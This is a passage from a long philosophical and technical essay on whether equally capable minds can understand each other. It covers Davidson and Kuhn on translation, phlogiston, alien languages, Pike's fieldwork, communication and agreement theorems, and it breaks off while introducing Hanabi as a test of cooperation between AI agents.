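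Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, objects that Nagel never addresses Davidson's reason, the appeal to Tarski, and only explains why it is natural to disagree with Davidson. This is fair, but Tarski's requirement may not support as strong a conclusion as Davidson drew from it. It specifies what we need to state a theory of truth for a language. In 1800 nobody could read Egyptian hieroglyphs, but a traveller could sensibly wonder whether an inscription gave the true length of a king's reign. Davidson could reply that the traveller was assuming someone would read it one day, but whether the inscription was true doesn't seem to depend on that assumption. And if we met sentences that English cannot translate, we might add words to English until it could, and then write down the statements Tarski required.

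Edward's own defence of Davidson uses the example of a child who knows how to play chess. She watches a game in which one player resigns. The players explain that there was a forced mate in four moves and demonstrate it on the board, but she doesn't follow. Tests show that she never will, except in very simple positions, even though she has every concept in the explanation, including king, move and checkmate. Edward concludes that Davidson can allow for truths that we could never grasp. Superior beings might state them in sentences that translate well into English, and we would be unable to understand the English.

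If this is right, Davidson's argument supports the claim that we could translate any language, but not that we would understand what its speakers say. The child is less capable than the players, but equally capable minds can have the same difficulty. Mathematicians know what every symbol in the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis means, but none of them can yet say why the theorem is true.

Nagel's example also concerns unequal minds, and the failure goes only one way, since we can follow the nine-year-olds. Davidson set such asymmetries aside. A mutual failure would require two communities with different permanent gaps. One might learn about shapes as easily as adults do but never get beyond a nine-year-old's grasp of probability, while the other had the reverse problem. They could solve equally many problems and talk easily about food and weather, but each would never be able to follow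 some of the other's best reasoning. Davidson's argument against total failure doesn't rule this out, because the communities can translate most of what they say. Whether any general reasoner could have such a gap is the same question as in the dispute about universality.

### Learning what we cannot translate

Davidson objected that people who believe in untranslatable conceptual schemes keep translating them. He said Kuhn was brilliant at describing science before a revolution using the language we have used since. Kuhn replied that he had been teaching his readers an old language, which is different from translating it. According to Melogno (2020), Kuhn drew this distinction in 1983 partly to answer objections from Davidson and another philosopher, Hilary Putnam.

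Kuhn first met the problem in the 1940s, when he was a graduate student in physics and much of Aristotle's physics seemed like nonsense to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* describes how the text suddenly made sense once he stopped reading modern meanings into it. For example, the Greek word translated as "motion" covers growth and decay as well as change of place. He later called theories that differ in this way incommensurable, a term from geometry. The side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit, however small, measures both exactly. We can still compare their lengths, and Kuhn insisted that we can compare incommensurable theories too, even though there is no common language into which both can be translated without loss.

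By 1990, in *The Road Since Structure*, Kuhn had narrowed his claim to words for kinds of things, such as "dog" or "planet". He held that two kinds in one language may not overlap unless one contains the other. All dogs are mammals, but no dog is a cat. If we met an animal that was both a dog and a cat, we would have to redraw our categories instead of adding a new one.

Astronomy shows what he meant. For followers of Ptolemy, the planets were the Moon, Mercury, Venus, the Sun, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, the seven bodies that wander among the stars. For Copernicus, they included the Earth but not the Sun or the Moon. The two groups share five members, but neither contains the other. We can describe Ptolemy's group in modern English, as above. But his followers treated it as a natural kind, and expected what they learned about one member to be a guide to the rest. Modern astronomers can't treat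 both groups that way at once, since they would then have conflicting expectations about Mars.

People can still learn both systems, but Kuhn said this makes them "bilinguals, not translators", who must always remember which community they are talking to. *Dubbing and Redubbing* describes how physics students become fluent in Newton's language. They learn "force", "mass" and "weight" together, from examples and from laws that contain the new words, rather than from definitions. The hardest part is giving up the older intuition that throwing a stone requires a force but letting it fall does not. For Newton, a thrown stone and a falling stone both move under a force, and only motion in a straight line at constant speed needs none. Kuhn remembered a lecturer demonstrating this by sliding a block of ice across a sheet of glass.

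### Translating phlogiston

The best-known test of Kuhn's claim is the theory of phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist. Most chemists of the mid-eighteenth century believed that things burn because they contain phlogiston, which escapes in the fire. They thought a metal heated in air lost its phlogiston and crumbled into a powder called a calx. Heating the calx with charcoal, which they thought was rich in phlogiston, returned the phlogiston to the calx and turned it back into metal. In their view, a candle in a closed jar went out because the air could hold no more phlogiston.

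We now explain all this with oxygen. A burning metal takes up oxygen, charcoal removes the oxygen again, and the candle goes out because the oxygen runs low. The Victorian scholar William Whewell thought we could translate the old explanations simply by inverting them, replacing each statement that phlogiston left something with one that oxygen joined it.

Whewell's rule works for the three examples above, but it fails when phlogiston is identified with a particular substance. In the 1780s Joseph Priestley heated a calx of lead in what he called inflammable air, which is our hydrogen. The gas disappeared and the metal returned, so he concluded that inflammable air was phlogiston. Whewell's rule would turn this into the nonsensical claim that hydrogen is a lack of oxygen. If we instead translate "phlogiston" as "hydrogen", the statement that charcoal is rich in phlogiston becomes the false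 statement that charcoal is rich in hydrogen.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed choosing a translation case by case, according to what the chemist was dealing with. "Dephlogisticated air", for instance, usually refers to oxygen. Kuhn (1983) replied in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, where he distinguished translating a theory from interpreting it and argued that preserving what the words refer to is not enough. Priestley's experiment shows why. He reasoned that charcoal and inflammable air both restore metals because they supply the same substance. If we use one word for charcoal and another for the gas, each sentence may be true, but the translation loses his reason for connecting the two.

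The two theories also disagree about which substances are simple. Priestley held that every metal is a compound of phlogiston and its calx, whereas his opponents held that metals are simple and calces are compounds. Mètode's *Principles, elements and substances* argues that such changes made the new chemistry far more than a reversal of the old one.

Even so, phlogiston isn't hard to understand. Anyone who has followed the last few paragraphs can work out that a candle should burn longer in dephlogisticated air, because such air has more room for phlogiston. They can also point out that a metal gains weight when it turns to calx, which is a problem for the theory because the metal is supposed to have lost phlogiston. We have been using "understanding" to mean the ability to restate a theory, extend it and find its weak point, and none of that requires a modern word for phlogiston.

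The chemists of the time could do this too. Priestley never accepted the oxygen theory, but he could state it accurately, and he even gave his opponents' best example, which was that mercury turns into a red calx when gently heated in air and becomes liquid metal again when heated more strongly, with no charcoal to supply phlogiston. He and Antoine Lavoisier, who led the other side, were both able experimenters, and they remained intelligible to each other even though their theories were incommensurable and they disagreed about almost everything important in their subject.

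Much of the dispute between Davidson and Kuhn comes from their different definitions of translation. For Kuhn, a translation replaces each expression with another according to a fixed manual, and the new sentence must be true in exactly the same cases as the old one. By this standard even "the cat sat on the mat" has no French translation, because French divides floor coverings differently and a speaker must choose between words such as *tapis*, *paillasson* and *carpette*. Davidson requires only that we can say in our language what would make the foreign sentence true, and he could allow us several sentences or a new word to do it. Kuhn agreed that a speaker of one language can, with enough imagination and persistence, understand anything that people say in another. The theories he called untranslatable are therefore poor evidence that minds can be permanently unintelligible to each other.

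Kuhn did think languages would go on dividing. After a scientific revolution there are usually more specialities, each with its own vocabulary, and he compared this to the formation of new species. No common language can express everything known in all the specialities. He came to believe, reluctantly, that science could not gain more powerful tools for thinking without this division, and that trying to reunify science might slow its progress. If he was right, equally able people will become less and less intelligible to each other as they learn more. Each gap would take perhaps a few years of study to close, but nobody has time to close more than a few.

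### Alien structure

All of these examples involve human languages, which are built from similar parts. For example, the sentence "Socrates is wise" picks out an object and attributes a property to it. In *Alien Structure* (2024), Matti Eklund, a philosopher at Uppsala, asks whether there could be languages built from other kinds of parts, and whether reality might have features that only those languages are suited to express.

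In the handout *Three Kinds of Alienness*, Eklund (2024) calls one language alien relative to another if it has additional kinds of expression, or additional ways of combining them. Two languages could therefore each be alien to the other, if each had some kind of expression that the other lacked. Strange vocabulary does not make a language alien in this sense. In a story by Jorge Luis Borges, people speak without nouns. Instead of saying that the moon rose above the river, they say, roughly, that it mooned upward behind the onstreaming. In IAI's *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, Eklund says that this language is still well within familiar territory, because it is built on verbs.

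One objection is that if we can discuss alien structure in English, English can apparently express it. Eklund replies that we can describe such structure without presenting it. Suppose the sentence "A" means the same as "Socrates is wise". Both are true in the same circumstances, but only "Socrates is wise" presents an object and its property. Similarly, an English sentence might be true in the same circumstances as an alien one without presenting the structure that the alien sentence presents.

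Richardson (2026) disputes this in *How to Speak an Alien Language*. Suppose that angels speak an alien language that includes the word "flurg". We can introduce a word, F, and stipulate that it refers to whatever "flurg" refers to. Eklund had anticipated this move and objected that F would not represent the thing in the same way as "flurg". Richardson answers that we can also copy the way "flurg" represents it. Even the letter A can display an object and a property, if we agree that its crossbar stands for Socrates, that the rest of it stands for wisdom, and that joining them means that Socrates is wise.

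The parts of our notation have to combine in a way that mirrors how the alien parts combine. Mathematicians call this kind of correspondence a homomorphism, and logarithms are an example. The base-10 logarithm of 100 is 2 and that of 1,000 is 3, and adding them gives 5, the logarithm of 100 × 1,000. Adding logarithms mirrors multiplying the original numbers, so people used to multiply large numbers by looking up their logarithms and adding them. Richardson argues that such a correspondence would let human languages represent anything that any language can represent.

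But representing something takes much less than understanding it. Someone who knows only that F refers to whatever angels call "flurg" cannot say whether flurgs can overlap, or what would follow if there were two of them. Richardson accepts this, and proposes that we call a language alien when understanding it directly requires mental resources that we don't use for human languages. We understand a language directly when we grasp what someone says on hearing it, without first working out what the sounds mean. By this definition, we could speak an alien language and know what its sentences mean, but still lack the kind of understanding we have of our own language.

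Richardson places the obstacle in the mind rather than in the language, so Davidson's argument doesn't apply to it. The obstacle could also arise between equally capable minds, since they might use quite different mental resources. Neither Richardson nor Eklund shows that any such mind exists. Eklund even allows that we might in principle learn to use an alien language the way children learn their first one. Lacking direct understanding may only slow us down, as it does a beginner in German, who can still find the flaw in an argument.

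### Twenty minutes with a stranger

Quine's linguist has real counterparts. In 1935 Kenneth Pike, an American missionary, went to live among the Mixtec of southern Mexico. According to Headland (2001), neither he nor they knew Spanish, so he had to learn Mixtec without a shared language. The next year, when Pike was back in Arkansas, one of his students asked what would happen if they had no translation to rely on. She spoke Dutch, so he showed her by starting to learn it from her on the spot.

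Pike turned this into a public performance that he repeated for decades. *The monolingual approach in American linguistic fieldwork* (Thomas, 2020) describes a performance that a Michigan television studio recorded in 1977. Pike doesn't know what language the other man will speak. He greets him in Mixtec, which the man doesn't know, and writes down the reply as a greeting. Then he holds up an object and asks in Mixtec what it is. After doing this twice, he stops using Mixtec and just holds things up with an expectant look.

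Pike moves on from single objects to colours and numbers, then to phrases such as "my leaf" or "big leaf". To get sentences with different kinds of verbs, he lets a stick fall and pretends to hit the man. He compares sentences that differ in only one respect to tell which sound marks the difference. After twenty minutes he has covered the whiteboards, and he explains the language's sounds and basic grammar to the audience. The man switches to English only then, goes through Pike's guesses with him and reveals that the language is Javanese.

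Monolingual demonstrations don't always go so well. In *On Planning for a Monolingual Demonstration*, Pike (1996) recalls holding up a stick in front of a large academic audience to get the word for it. He was given a sentence meaning "That is something that you kill birds with", which held him up for an hour. On another occasion he wanted the words for "You are walking" and then "He is walking", but for the second his helper said, "He is a good man, isn't he?" Another time, he was explaining the structure of what he took to be a single language while the woman helping him answered in three. She used a formal one for greetings, another for things in her home and a third for things she bought at the market.

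These problems closely resemble Quine's, but more conversation solved them. Fluency takes much longer than twenty minutes. The linguist Daniel Everett, who lived among the Pirahã people of the Amazon for twenty years and learned their language, estimates that working without an interpreter adds about six months to a project. Strictly monolingual work is uncommon because someone local usually shares a language with the visitor, according to Language Log's *Language learning in the field*. But linguists have done it often enough to show that an unknown human language is only a temporary barrier.

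The same conclusion may not hold for every possible language. When Pike holds up a leaf, he relies on the other man to see it, treat it as one object, and understand that a raised eyebrow is a question. Thomas observes that Pike took for granted that people would read his gestures correctly. Both men have hands, eat fruit, know what it is to be hit, and live at the same speed. Pike himself explained the method's success by saying that "mankind is one". The method would fail from the start with a creature that took a month to notice a leaf, or that had no idea why anyone would want to name one.

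Shared experience of family life can also help people translate. In 1915 the linguist Edward Sapir was struggling to work with Ishi, the last speaker of a Californian language called Southern Yana, who knew very little English. Sapir laid out coloured paper clips on a table as a family tree, with one colour for males and another for females, and Ishi gave him the words for relatives. The clips worked because both men already knew what mothers, brothers and uncles were. Beings who reproduced by splitting in two would not have understood what the clips represented.

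Charity depends on such common ground too, because to match sentences to circumstances, an interpreter must be able to notice what the speakers are responding to. Instruments would help with creatures that sense magnetism, or that perceive by echoes as Nagel's bats do. Counting pebbles might help with almost anyone, since the number would be the same on any planet. It is less clear how anyone would get from counting to discussing why a proof works. Computer scientists have studied mathematically how two strangers might learn to communicate at all.

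### If Davidson is right

If Davidson's argument succeeds, we can never have good reason to say that a group speaks a language that nobody could translate any significant part of. This rules out total and permanent failure of translation, provided we recognise the speakers as speakers. Nagel would object to that condition. The swirling patterns on Wolfram's planet might be conversation that we mistake for weather, and Nagel would say that our inability to tell has no bearing on whether they are. Davidson would reply that we have given the word "conversation" no meaning here. Nagel seems right that something can exist without our being able to recognise it, but he gives no reason to think that such conversation does.

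Davidson's argument is compatible with every other kind of failure discussed so far. It allows gaps in particular subjects, as long as the two sides agree about enough else, and it allows one side to understand the other but not the reverse. It also allows someone to translate an argument perfectly without understanding it, like the child at the chessboard. And it sets no limit on how long interpretation may take, because Davidson asked only whether translation is possible. Two equally capable minds might quickly agree about rocks, weather and small numbers, which is enough to begin charitable interpretation, and still need centuries before either could follow the other's physics.

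## What mathematics says about understanding an equal

Pike could start with a leaf and a raised eyebrow because the man he was talking to also had hands and a face. Computer scientists have studied what two strangers could do with much less in common. In *Universal semantic communication I*, Juba and Sudan (2008) asked whether two intelligent beings could communicate meaningfully "without any common language or background", and answered with a theorem. That theorem and four others settle parts of our question exactly, but each replaces understanding with something easier to define.

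### Trying every interpreter

Bob has some hard yes-or-no problems. Alice can solve them and is willing to help, but Bob doesn't know her language. He works through a list of all possible interpreters, which are programs that turn his questions into messages for Alice and her replies into answers for him. He tries one, checks the answer, and moves on to the next if the check fails. If any interpreter on the list works with Alice, he will eventually reach it.

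This depends on Bob being able to check an answer he couldn't work out himself. A conversation can make that possible, because it can prove things that are beyond the listener. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. The man puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the friend would be guessing, and would have about a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row. After twenty correct answers the man can be confident that the colours differ, even though he still doesn't know what red looks like.

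Computer scientists call such conversations interactive proofs. They work for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Juba and Sudan proved that Bob can solve the hardest problems in this class with the help of any Alice who could help someone. They also proved that the method does not work for any problem outside the class.

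In that version Alice had to be far more powerful than Bob. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) extended the idea to goals of every kind and dropped this condition, so its theorem also covers equals. Bob now needs only "sensing", a test of whether the conversation is making progress towards his goal. The test must accept a good interpreter and eventually expose a failing one. A traveller with a foreign weather forecast can test a reading of it by seeing whether it rains. Someone with an unfamiliar printer can try one file format after another and look at what comes out. Given such a test, a single strategy succeeds with every partner who could have helped anybody.

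If both parties have goals, each can run this search, but each must also remain helpful to the other while searching. If both keep changing their language to suit the other, they might keep failing to match, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side. Goldreich and colleagues proved that both parties succeed if each one's search strategy also helps the other, but left open when such strategies exist.

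The search is extremely slow. An interpreter is a program, so we can write it as a string of bits. There are about a million strings of 20 bits, and trying one a minute would take two years. There are about 10^30 strings of 100 bits, and trying a trillion a second would take about 40 billion years, nearly three times the age of the universe. A string of 100 bits is about a dozen typed characters, far too few for an interpreter of any real language.

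No cleverer strategy avoids this problem in every case. Imagine a printer that ignores any message that doesn't begin with a secret password. It counts as helpful because anyone with the password can use it. Goldreich and colleagues proved that, for any user strategy, some password will cause a number of failures that grows exponentially with the password's length.

### What a good first guess is worth

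A partner who wants strangers to be able to communicate with them will not require a random password. *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* (Juba and Sudan, 2010) gives the example of PostScript printers, which require a file to begin with a particular string of characters. A blind search for that string would be hopeless, but a designer might expect any intelligent user to consider it a natural choice.

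They turned this into a measure. Alice gives each way of speaking a probability, and Bob has his own probabilities for what she expects. The overlap, α, is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for each way of speaking. If Alice gives pointing a probability of 0.6 and drumming 0.4, while Bob gives pointing 0.1 and flashing lights 0.9, they overlap only on pointing, and α is 0.1. Bob will try pointing in about one attempt out of ten. In general, the time he needs grows no faster than a fixed power of T/α, where T is the time Alice takes with the kind of partner she expects. If she insists on a random 100-bit password and he guesses blindly, α is about 10^-30.

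In these terms, Pike and the Javanese speaker had a large overlap. Equal ability does nothing to create such an overlap. Two minds could solve the same range of problems at the same speed and still disagree so much about which ways to begin are obvious that neither would try the other's for millennia.

In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) studied translation from recordings alone, with no bilingual texts. Their results suggest that it may be feasible if the animals' communication is complex enough. Complexity helps because a wrong translation of a long, intricate text will almost never make sense, whereas a wrong translation of a few grunts might by luck. Their bounds cover how much text a translator needs, but not how long it would take to find the translation.

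Some evidence also suggests that feedback alone is a poor way to build a large vocabulary. In the simulations from *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication* (2025), agents that learned from success and failure developed a working set of signals only when they had few meanings to express.

*Universal Semantic Communication II* (Juba and Sudan, 2008) explicitly defines understanding by results. Bob understands Alice to the extent that he can achieve a goal that needs her help. By this standard, a computer understands its printer. The colour-blind man has also reached his goal, even though he could not say what his friend would see in a third ball. Bob could make it his goal to grasp Alice's reasons, but, as with the search through every possible text, he can succeed only if there is an explanation he can follow.

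### How long does an interpreter have to be?

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a very short program. A record of a million coin tosses almost never has one much shorter than the record itself. The exact length depends on the programming language, so two minds that think in different languages may disagree about what is simple.

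Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proved in the 1960s that there is a limit to this disagreement, as *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) recounts. Write K_A(s) for the length of the shortest program for s in language A, and K_B(s) for its length in language B. For any two suitable universal languages there is a constant c such that, for every s,

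|K_A(s) − K_B(s)| ≤ c.

This is the invariance theorem, and an example shows why it holds. Suppose Bob can state a theory in 5,000 bits, and an interpreter for his language, written in Alice's, takes ten million bits. Alice can then describe the theory in 10,005,000 bits by writing out the interpreter and appending Bob's program. Her description of a single theory is about 2,000 times as long as his, but she needs to write out the interpreter only once. Over a library of 100,000 theories, the interpreter adds an average of 100 bits per theory.

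So if two general reasoners differ only in language, translating between them adds a fixed number of bits, however difficult the message is. Kolmogorov thought that for reasonable languages this number would be in the hundreds rather than the tens of thousands, small enough to make the complexity of *War and Peace* practically a definite number.

An interpreter hundreds of bits long is quick to read but far too long to guess. There are about 10^90 strings of 300 bits, so even on Kolmogorov's optimistic estimate, Bob's search through all the interpreters would be hopeless.

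The theorem also doesn't limit the size of the constant. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) explains how to make it as large as we like. We start with any language and any long string, and define a new language that is the same except that one very short program now prints that string. Even a string that was extremely complex in the old language becomes simple in the new one. We can also choose two strings and reverse which one counts as simpler. Families do something similar when they use one word to stand for a whole disastrous holiday. An outsider can't understand the word without hearing the full story.

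The theorem requires more than universality, which is why I wrote "suitable" above. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) describes a machine that can run any program but accepts programs only as rows of identical marks. A 20-bit program might need a row of a million marks, and each further bit would double the length. The shortest programs for the same output on two universal machines can therefore differ in length by much more than a constant.

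Bob could try sending Alice the interpreter. She would have to be able to read it, but they might agree on a very simple computer to write it for. Matthew Cook proved that one rule for updating a row of black and white cells is universal. There are only 256 rules of its kind, so a stranger could try them all. Bob and Alice would still have to agree on how to write a program as a row of cells, which could be the harder part. If they did, Alice could run any program Bob sent her.

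She would then be in the position of the clerk in Searle's room. Also, the invariance theorem limits only the length of her descriptions, not their running time, and a short program may run for longer than the universe lasts.

### Two programs with secret keys

The results so far assume that Alice is trying to help, or at least that someone can write down how she works. An observer who only watches what she does faces a different problem, which Leslie Valiant formalised in 1984. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) illustrates it with a child who learns to recognise dogs from a picture book. An adult says whether each picture shows a dog, and the child must find a rule that gives the right answer for most new pictures from the same source. Formally, the learner must find, in a reasonable time and with a probability of at least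 1 − δ, a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases.

In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant proved that some quite simple rules cannot be learned efficiently if certain ciphers are secure. One of the problems they used concerns the remainders of square numbers, and a toy version shows how the argument works.

Let N be 77, which is 7 × 11. Alice's rule is to say yes to a number if some square leaves that number as its remainder on division by 77. She says yes to 23, because 10 × 10 is 77 + 23. If she knows the two primes, she can decide any case quickly. Squares leave a remainder of 1, 2 or 4 on division by 7, and of 1, 3, 4, 5 or 9 on division by 11, if we leave out multiples of the two primes. The number 23 leaves 2 and 1, so it passes both tests. The number 17 leaves 3 and 6 and fails both. (We give Alice only numbers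 that pass both tests or fail both, because there is a quick way to spot the others without knowing the primes.)

Anyone can factor 77, but if N has 600 digits, nobody knows a fast way to find its primes on an ordinary computer. Without the primes, nobody knows a fast way to predict Alice's answers much better than guessing, either. Watching her doesn't help, because Bob could have made the examples himself. He gets a yes case by squaring any number. Given a single no case, such as 17, he can multiply it by a yes case to get another: 17 × 23 is 391, which leaves a remainder of 6, and 6 fails both tests. If some method could learn Alice's rule from examples, Bob could use it on examples he made himself to break any cipher that relies on this problem.

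The program Alice needs is short. *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's* (2014) lists the kinds of rules that Kearns and Valiant showed to be hard to learn. They include formulas made of "and", "or" and "not", and even finite automata, which have no tape to write on. Better concepts would not help Bob, because the result holds whatever form his hypotheses take.

Pseudorandom functions are a more general example. Such a function has a secret key, and nobody without the key can efficiently tell its answers from coin tosses, even if they choose the questions. Pseudorandom functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Suppose Alice and Bob are two copies of one such program, with the same speed, memory and skill but separate random 128-bit keys. Each could watch the other for years and ask any question, and still predict the next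 answer no better than chance. No practical amount of effort would change this.

But this isn't a failure of understanding in our sense, because Alice and Bob use the same method and each knows it perfectly. Bob can describe every step Alice takes and say what would go wrong if she skipped one. He lacks only 128 bits, the equivalent of a cipher's key, which she could send him in a short message. The two programs are intelligible to each other without being predictable, the reverse of the bed salesman in the Monty Python sketch.

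A worrying variant would be a mind that depends on something like a key but can't state it, much as people recognise faces easily but can't say how. If part of Alice's skill worked like a pseudorandom function whose key she couldn't read, she couldn't tell Bob the key and he could never infer it from her behaviour, so he would have to look inside her to find it. I know of no reason to think that brains contain anything like this. A key is useful because it hides something, while skills that help an animal cope with the world usually track patterns that others can track too, as children do when they learn to recognise dogs.

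The assumptions could also be false. If P equals NP, one-way functions don't exist, and Bob could efficiently find a small program that fits Alice's answers.

### When one mind's concepts fix another's

Secret keys are an extreme case in which behaviour reveals almost nothing. At the other extreme, two minds may make exactly the same predictions and still think in different concepts, a worry Quine raised with his "Gavagai" example. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that guarantee one mind's concept can be expressed in terms of the other's.

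Their term for a concept is a latent variable, something a mind doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Consider a dealer who takes one card from each of two packs. The colours always match, but otherwise the draws are random. Call the cards X1 and X2, and let Λ be Alice's concept. There are three conditions:

- Agreement on observables: Alice and Bob give every pair of cards the same probability, so P_A(X1, X2) = P_B(X1, X2).
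- Mediation: the concept explains everything that links the two cards. Once we know its value, one card tells us nothing more about the other, so P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × P(X2 | Λ). This must hold for Alice's concept and for Bob's.
- Redundancy: either card alone is enough to work out the concept, so Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. This has to hold only for Alice's.

A concept that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. Colour is one here, since each card shows it and nothing else connects the cards. Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Alice's concept is a natural latent, Bob's concept determines Alice's. Bob might use a clumsy concept such as "the colour, plus the exact card from the first pack", but anyone who knows its value also knows the colour.

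This is because mediation requires anything the cards have in common to come through Bob's concept. Redundancy means that each card fixes the value of Alice's concept, so the two cards always give the same value. That is possible only if Bob's concept determines that value.

The converse also holds, so natural latents are the only concepts with this guarantee. Bob could use a complete description of the first card as his concept, because it satisfies mediation trivially. Alice's concept can follow from his only if the first card alone determines it. By the same argument, the second card alone must also determine it. If Alice had adopted the clumsy concept and Bob had used colour, he could never have recovered which card came from the first pack.

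Real cases are seldom this tidy, so it matters that the theorem survives small errors. We can measure leftover uncertainty in bits, where 0 means certainty and 1 is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If mediation fails by at most ε_med and redundancy by at most ε_red, then the uncertainty about Alice's concept, given Bob's, is at most

ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell give an example with a coin of unknown bias. Carol tosses it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats the process. Her concept is the winning side, and Bob's is the exact bias. The tosses are independent given the bias, so ε_med is 0. The two batches nearly always have the same winner unless the coin is close to fair. Averaged over all possible biases, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the winner of the first. The theorem then guarantees that Bob's concept determines Carol's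 to within about 0.12 bits. He will know which side won unless the coin is almost fair, in which case Carol's two batches may also disagree.

Temperature is a more important example. Every small region of a gas at equilibrium gives almost the same temperature reading, and once we know the temperature, the detailed motions in one region tell us practically nothing about those in another. So if aliens could predict gases as well as we do and had a concept that explained why separate regions match, we could recover temperature from that concept. This gives us some reason to hope that we could discuss physics with them.

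The errors can also be large, and then the bound guarantees nothing. A father's height and his son's are related, but you can't tell exactly what connects them from either height alone, so there may be no natural latent. Two minds could then explain the relation with concepts that don't determine each other, even if all their predictions were correct. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same two parts. Even where natural latents exist, Alice and Bob still have to find out which words refer to them.

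Even when the theorem guarantees that Bob's concept determines Alice's, the function from one to the other may be impractical to compute. Suppose every page in an archive carries the same two 600-digit numbers, each the product of two large primes. Alice thinks of the first number by its primes and the second as a whole, while Bob does the opposite. They expect the same of every page, and each one's concepts completely determine the other's, because a number has only one set of prime factors. Yet neither could work out the other's concepts in any practical time. They could solve the problem by telling each other the primes, so this is again a case of hidden information, but it shows that two minds can persistently fail to translate each other's concepts even when a translation is guaranteed to exist.

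### Agreeing without knowing why

Wentworth and Lorell start with two minds that already make the same predictions. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved a theorem about how minds with different evidence could come to do so. It concerns ideal Bayesians, which start with a probability for every possible state of the world and revise these by the rules of probability as they learn more. If two of them start with the same probabilities, and their current estimates of something are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know the estimates, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

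For example, Alice sees one of two coin tosses and Bob sees the other, and each estimates the chance that both landed heads. Alice sees heads, so she says the chance is a half. Bob infers that her coin was heads, because otherwise she would have said zero. He then says one if his own coin was also heads and zero if it was tails, and Alice agrees either way.

If the question is instead whether exactly one coin landed heads, Alice and Bob each give a probability of one half, whatever they have seen. They agree at once and learn nothing from each other, although their combined observations would answer the question.

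Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* proves that the agents can reach approximate agreement in a limited number of messages. He had expected to find that agreement takes too long, which might have explained why real disagreements seldom end so neatly. If the agents take turns announcing their estimates of some probability, they will agree to within ε after at most 1/(δε²) messages, except in cases whose total probability is at most δ. For example, they need at most 64 messages to agree to within 1/4 with probability at least 3/4. The limit doesn't depend on how much either agent knows. Two bits per message are enough, though the number of messages may then be larger by a constant factor.

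The proof relies on the fact that ideal Bayesians can never foresee the direction in which they will change their minds, because if they could, they would have changed them already. While they disagree by more than ε, each announcement therefore moves an estimate by about ε in an unpredictable direction. A random walk with steps of that size can stay between 0 and 1 for only about 1/ε² steps.

People don't change their minds in conversation the way ideal Bayesians would. Aaronson imagines Bob saying that there is a 5 per cent chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice replying that she thinks it is 90 per cent. We would expect Bob to move a little towards her estimate out of politeness. If they were ideal Bayesians with the same starting probabilities, Alice should expect his new estimate to average 90 per cent.

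Agents can also agree without being accurate, as they did on the second question about the coins, where each observation was worthless without the other. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a condition that excludes such cases. Roughly, what one agent knows must become less valuable once we also know what the other knows. If agents meet this condition and nearly agree, their estimates will also be close to the best estimate they could make by combining all their evidence. Agents who don't meet the condition can nearly agree for a long time and then disagree sharply.

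Reaching agreement in few messages also depends on what the agents tell each other. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) considers agents who announce the action they think best instead of a probability. They may have to exchange arbitrarily many bits before they agree, even on some problems that a short conversation could solve.

Working out what to say can take much longer than saying it. Aaronson found a way for agents with limited computing power to imitate ideal Bayesians, but the time it takes is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). If the agents only need their estimates to be within 1/4 of each other with probability 3/4, that expression is 262,144, and 2 raised to that power has about 79,000 digits. Aaronson calls the procedure impractical but expects that someone could improve it a great deal.

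These agents don't have to understand each other's reasons. Aumann's theorem holds even if neither knows what kind of evidence the other is relying on. Alice can be right to lower her confidence from 90 per cent to 40 per cent because of what Bob says, even if she can't restate his argument or say where it is weak. In much the same way, we accept a diagnosis when two doctors we trust agree on it, without needing to understand their reasoning.

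The theorem also assumes much of what mutually unintelligible minds would lack. Alice must know what Bob's words mean and what he would say in each possible state of the world, or she could learn nothing from his estimates. She must also have started with the same probabilities as he did. And ideal Bayesians already know everything that follows logically from what they know, so they would know whether a proof worked as soon as they had read it. They could never have a dispute like the one between Mochizuki and Scholze over Corollary 3.12, which has continued even though each has known the other's verdict since 2018.

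## Tests on AI systems of equal skill

The theorems about Alice and Bob show what can go wrong between two minds, but not how often it does. AI systems allow a more direct test, because researchers can train two programs by the same method, check that they are equally good at a task, pair them as strangers, and look at the numbers inside them. Nobody can do this with mathematicians. If the two programs fail to work together, they may have different conventions, so that the same signal means different things to each. They may also have different concepts, or no practice with unfamiliar partners.

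### Hanabi

Many of these tests use Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered from 1 to 5. The players try to build a pile in each colour, in order from 1 to 5, and score a point for every card they place, so a perfect score is 25. They hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's hand except their own.

On each turn a player can play a card, discard one or give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every card of that kind in a teammate's hand. Each hint uses one of the team's eight tokens, and discarding a card returns a token. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit on any pile, the team loses a life, and the game ends when it has lost three.

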